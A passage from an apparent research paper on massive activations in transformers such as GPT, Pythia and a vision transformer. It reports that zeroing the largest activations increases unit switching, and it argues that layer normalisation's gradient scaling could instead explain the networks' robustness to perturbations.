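| Pythia | 6.6% (41.2%) | 1.0% (21.1%) | 6.1% (40.6%) |

Zeroing the largest activations also increased the number of units that switched within a small neighbourhood of each input, from 47.6 to 62.0 in the vision transformer and from 11.7 to 43.1 in GPT. A transformer has no linear regions, so such a switch marks a bend in one unit's response rather than a boundary between regions.

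These results support the claim that massive activations keep units away from their switching points, but they are weaker evidence that this distance makes the networks more robust. Zeroing the largest activations more than halved GPT's accuracy, and a damaged network may be fragile for other reasons. Zeroing random activations is a weak control because most of them are small.

The size of the gradient could also be responsible. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the activations, so one huge activation shrinks all the others, along with any change an attacker has made to them. The network would then respond less steeply to a perturbation even if no unit had moved away from its switching point. The theorem of Fahradyan and colleagues doesn't cover normalisation or attention. Zeroing the huge activations changes both the slope and the number of switches, so the experiment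 can't separate the two explanations.
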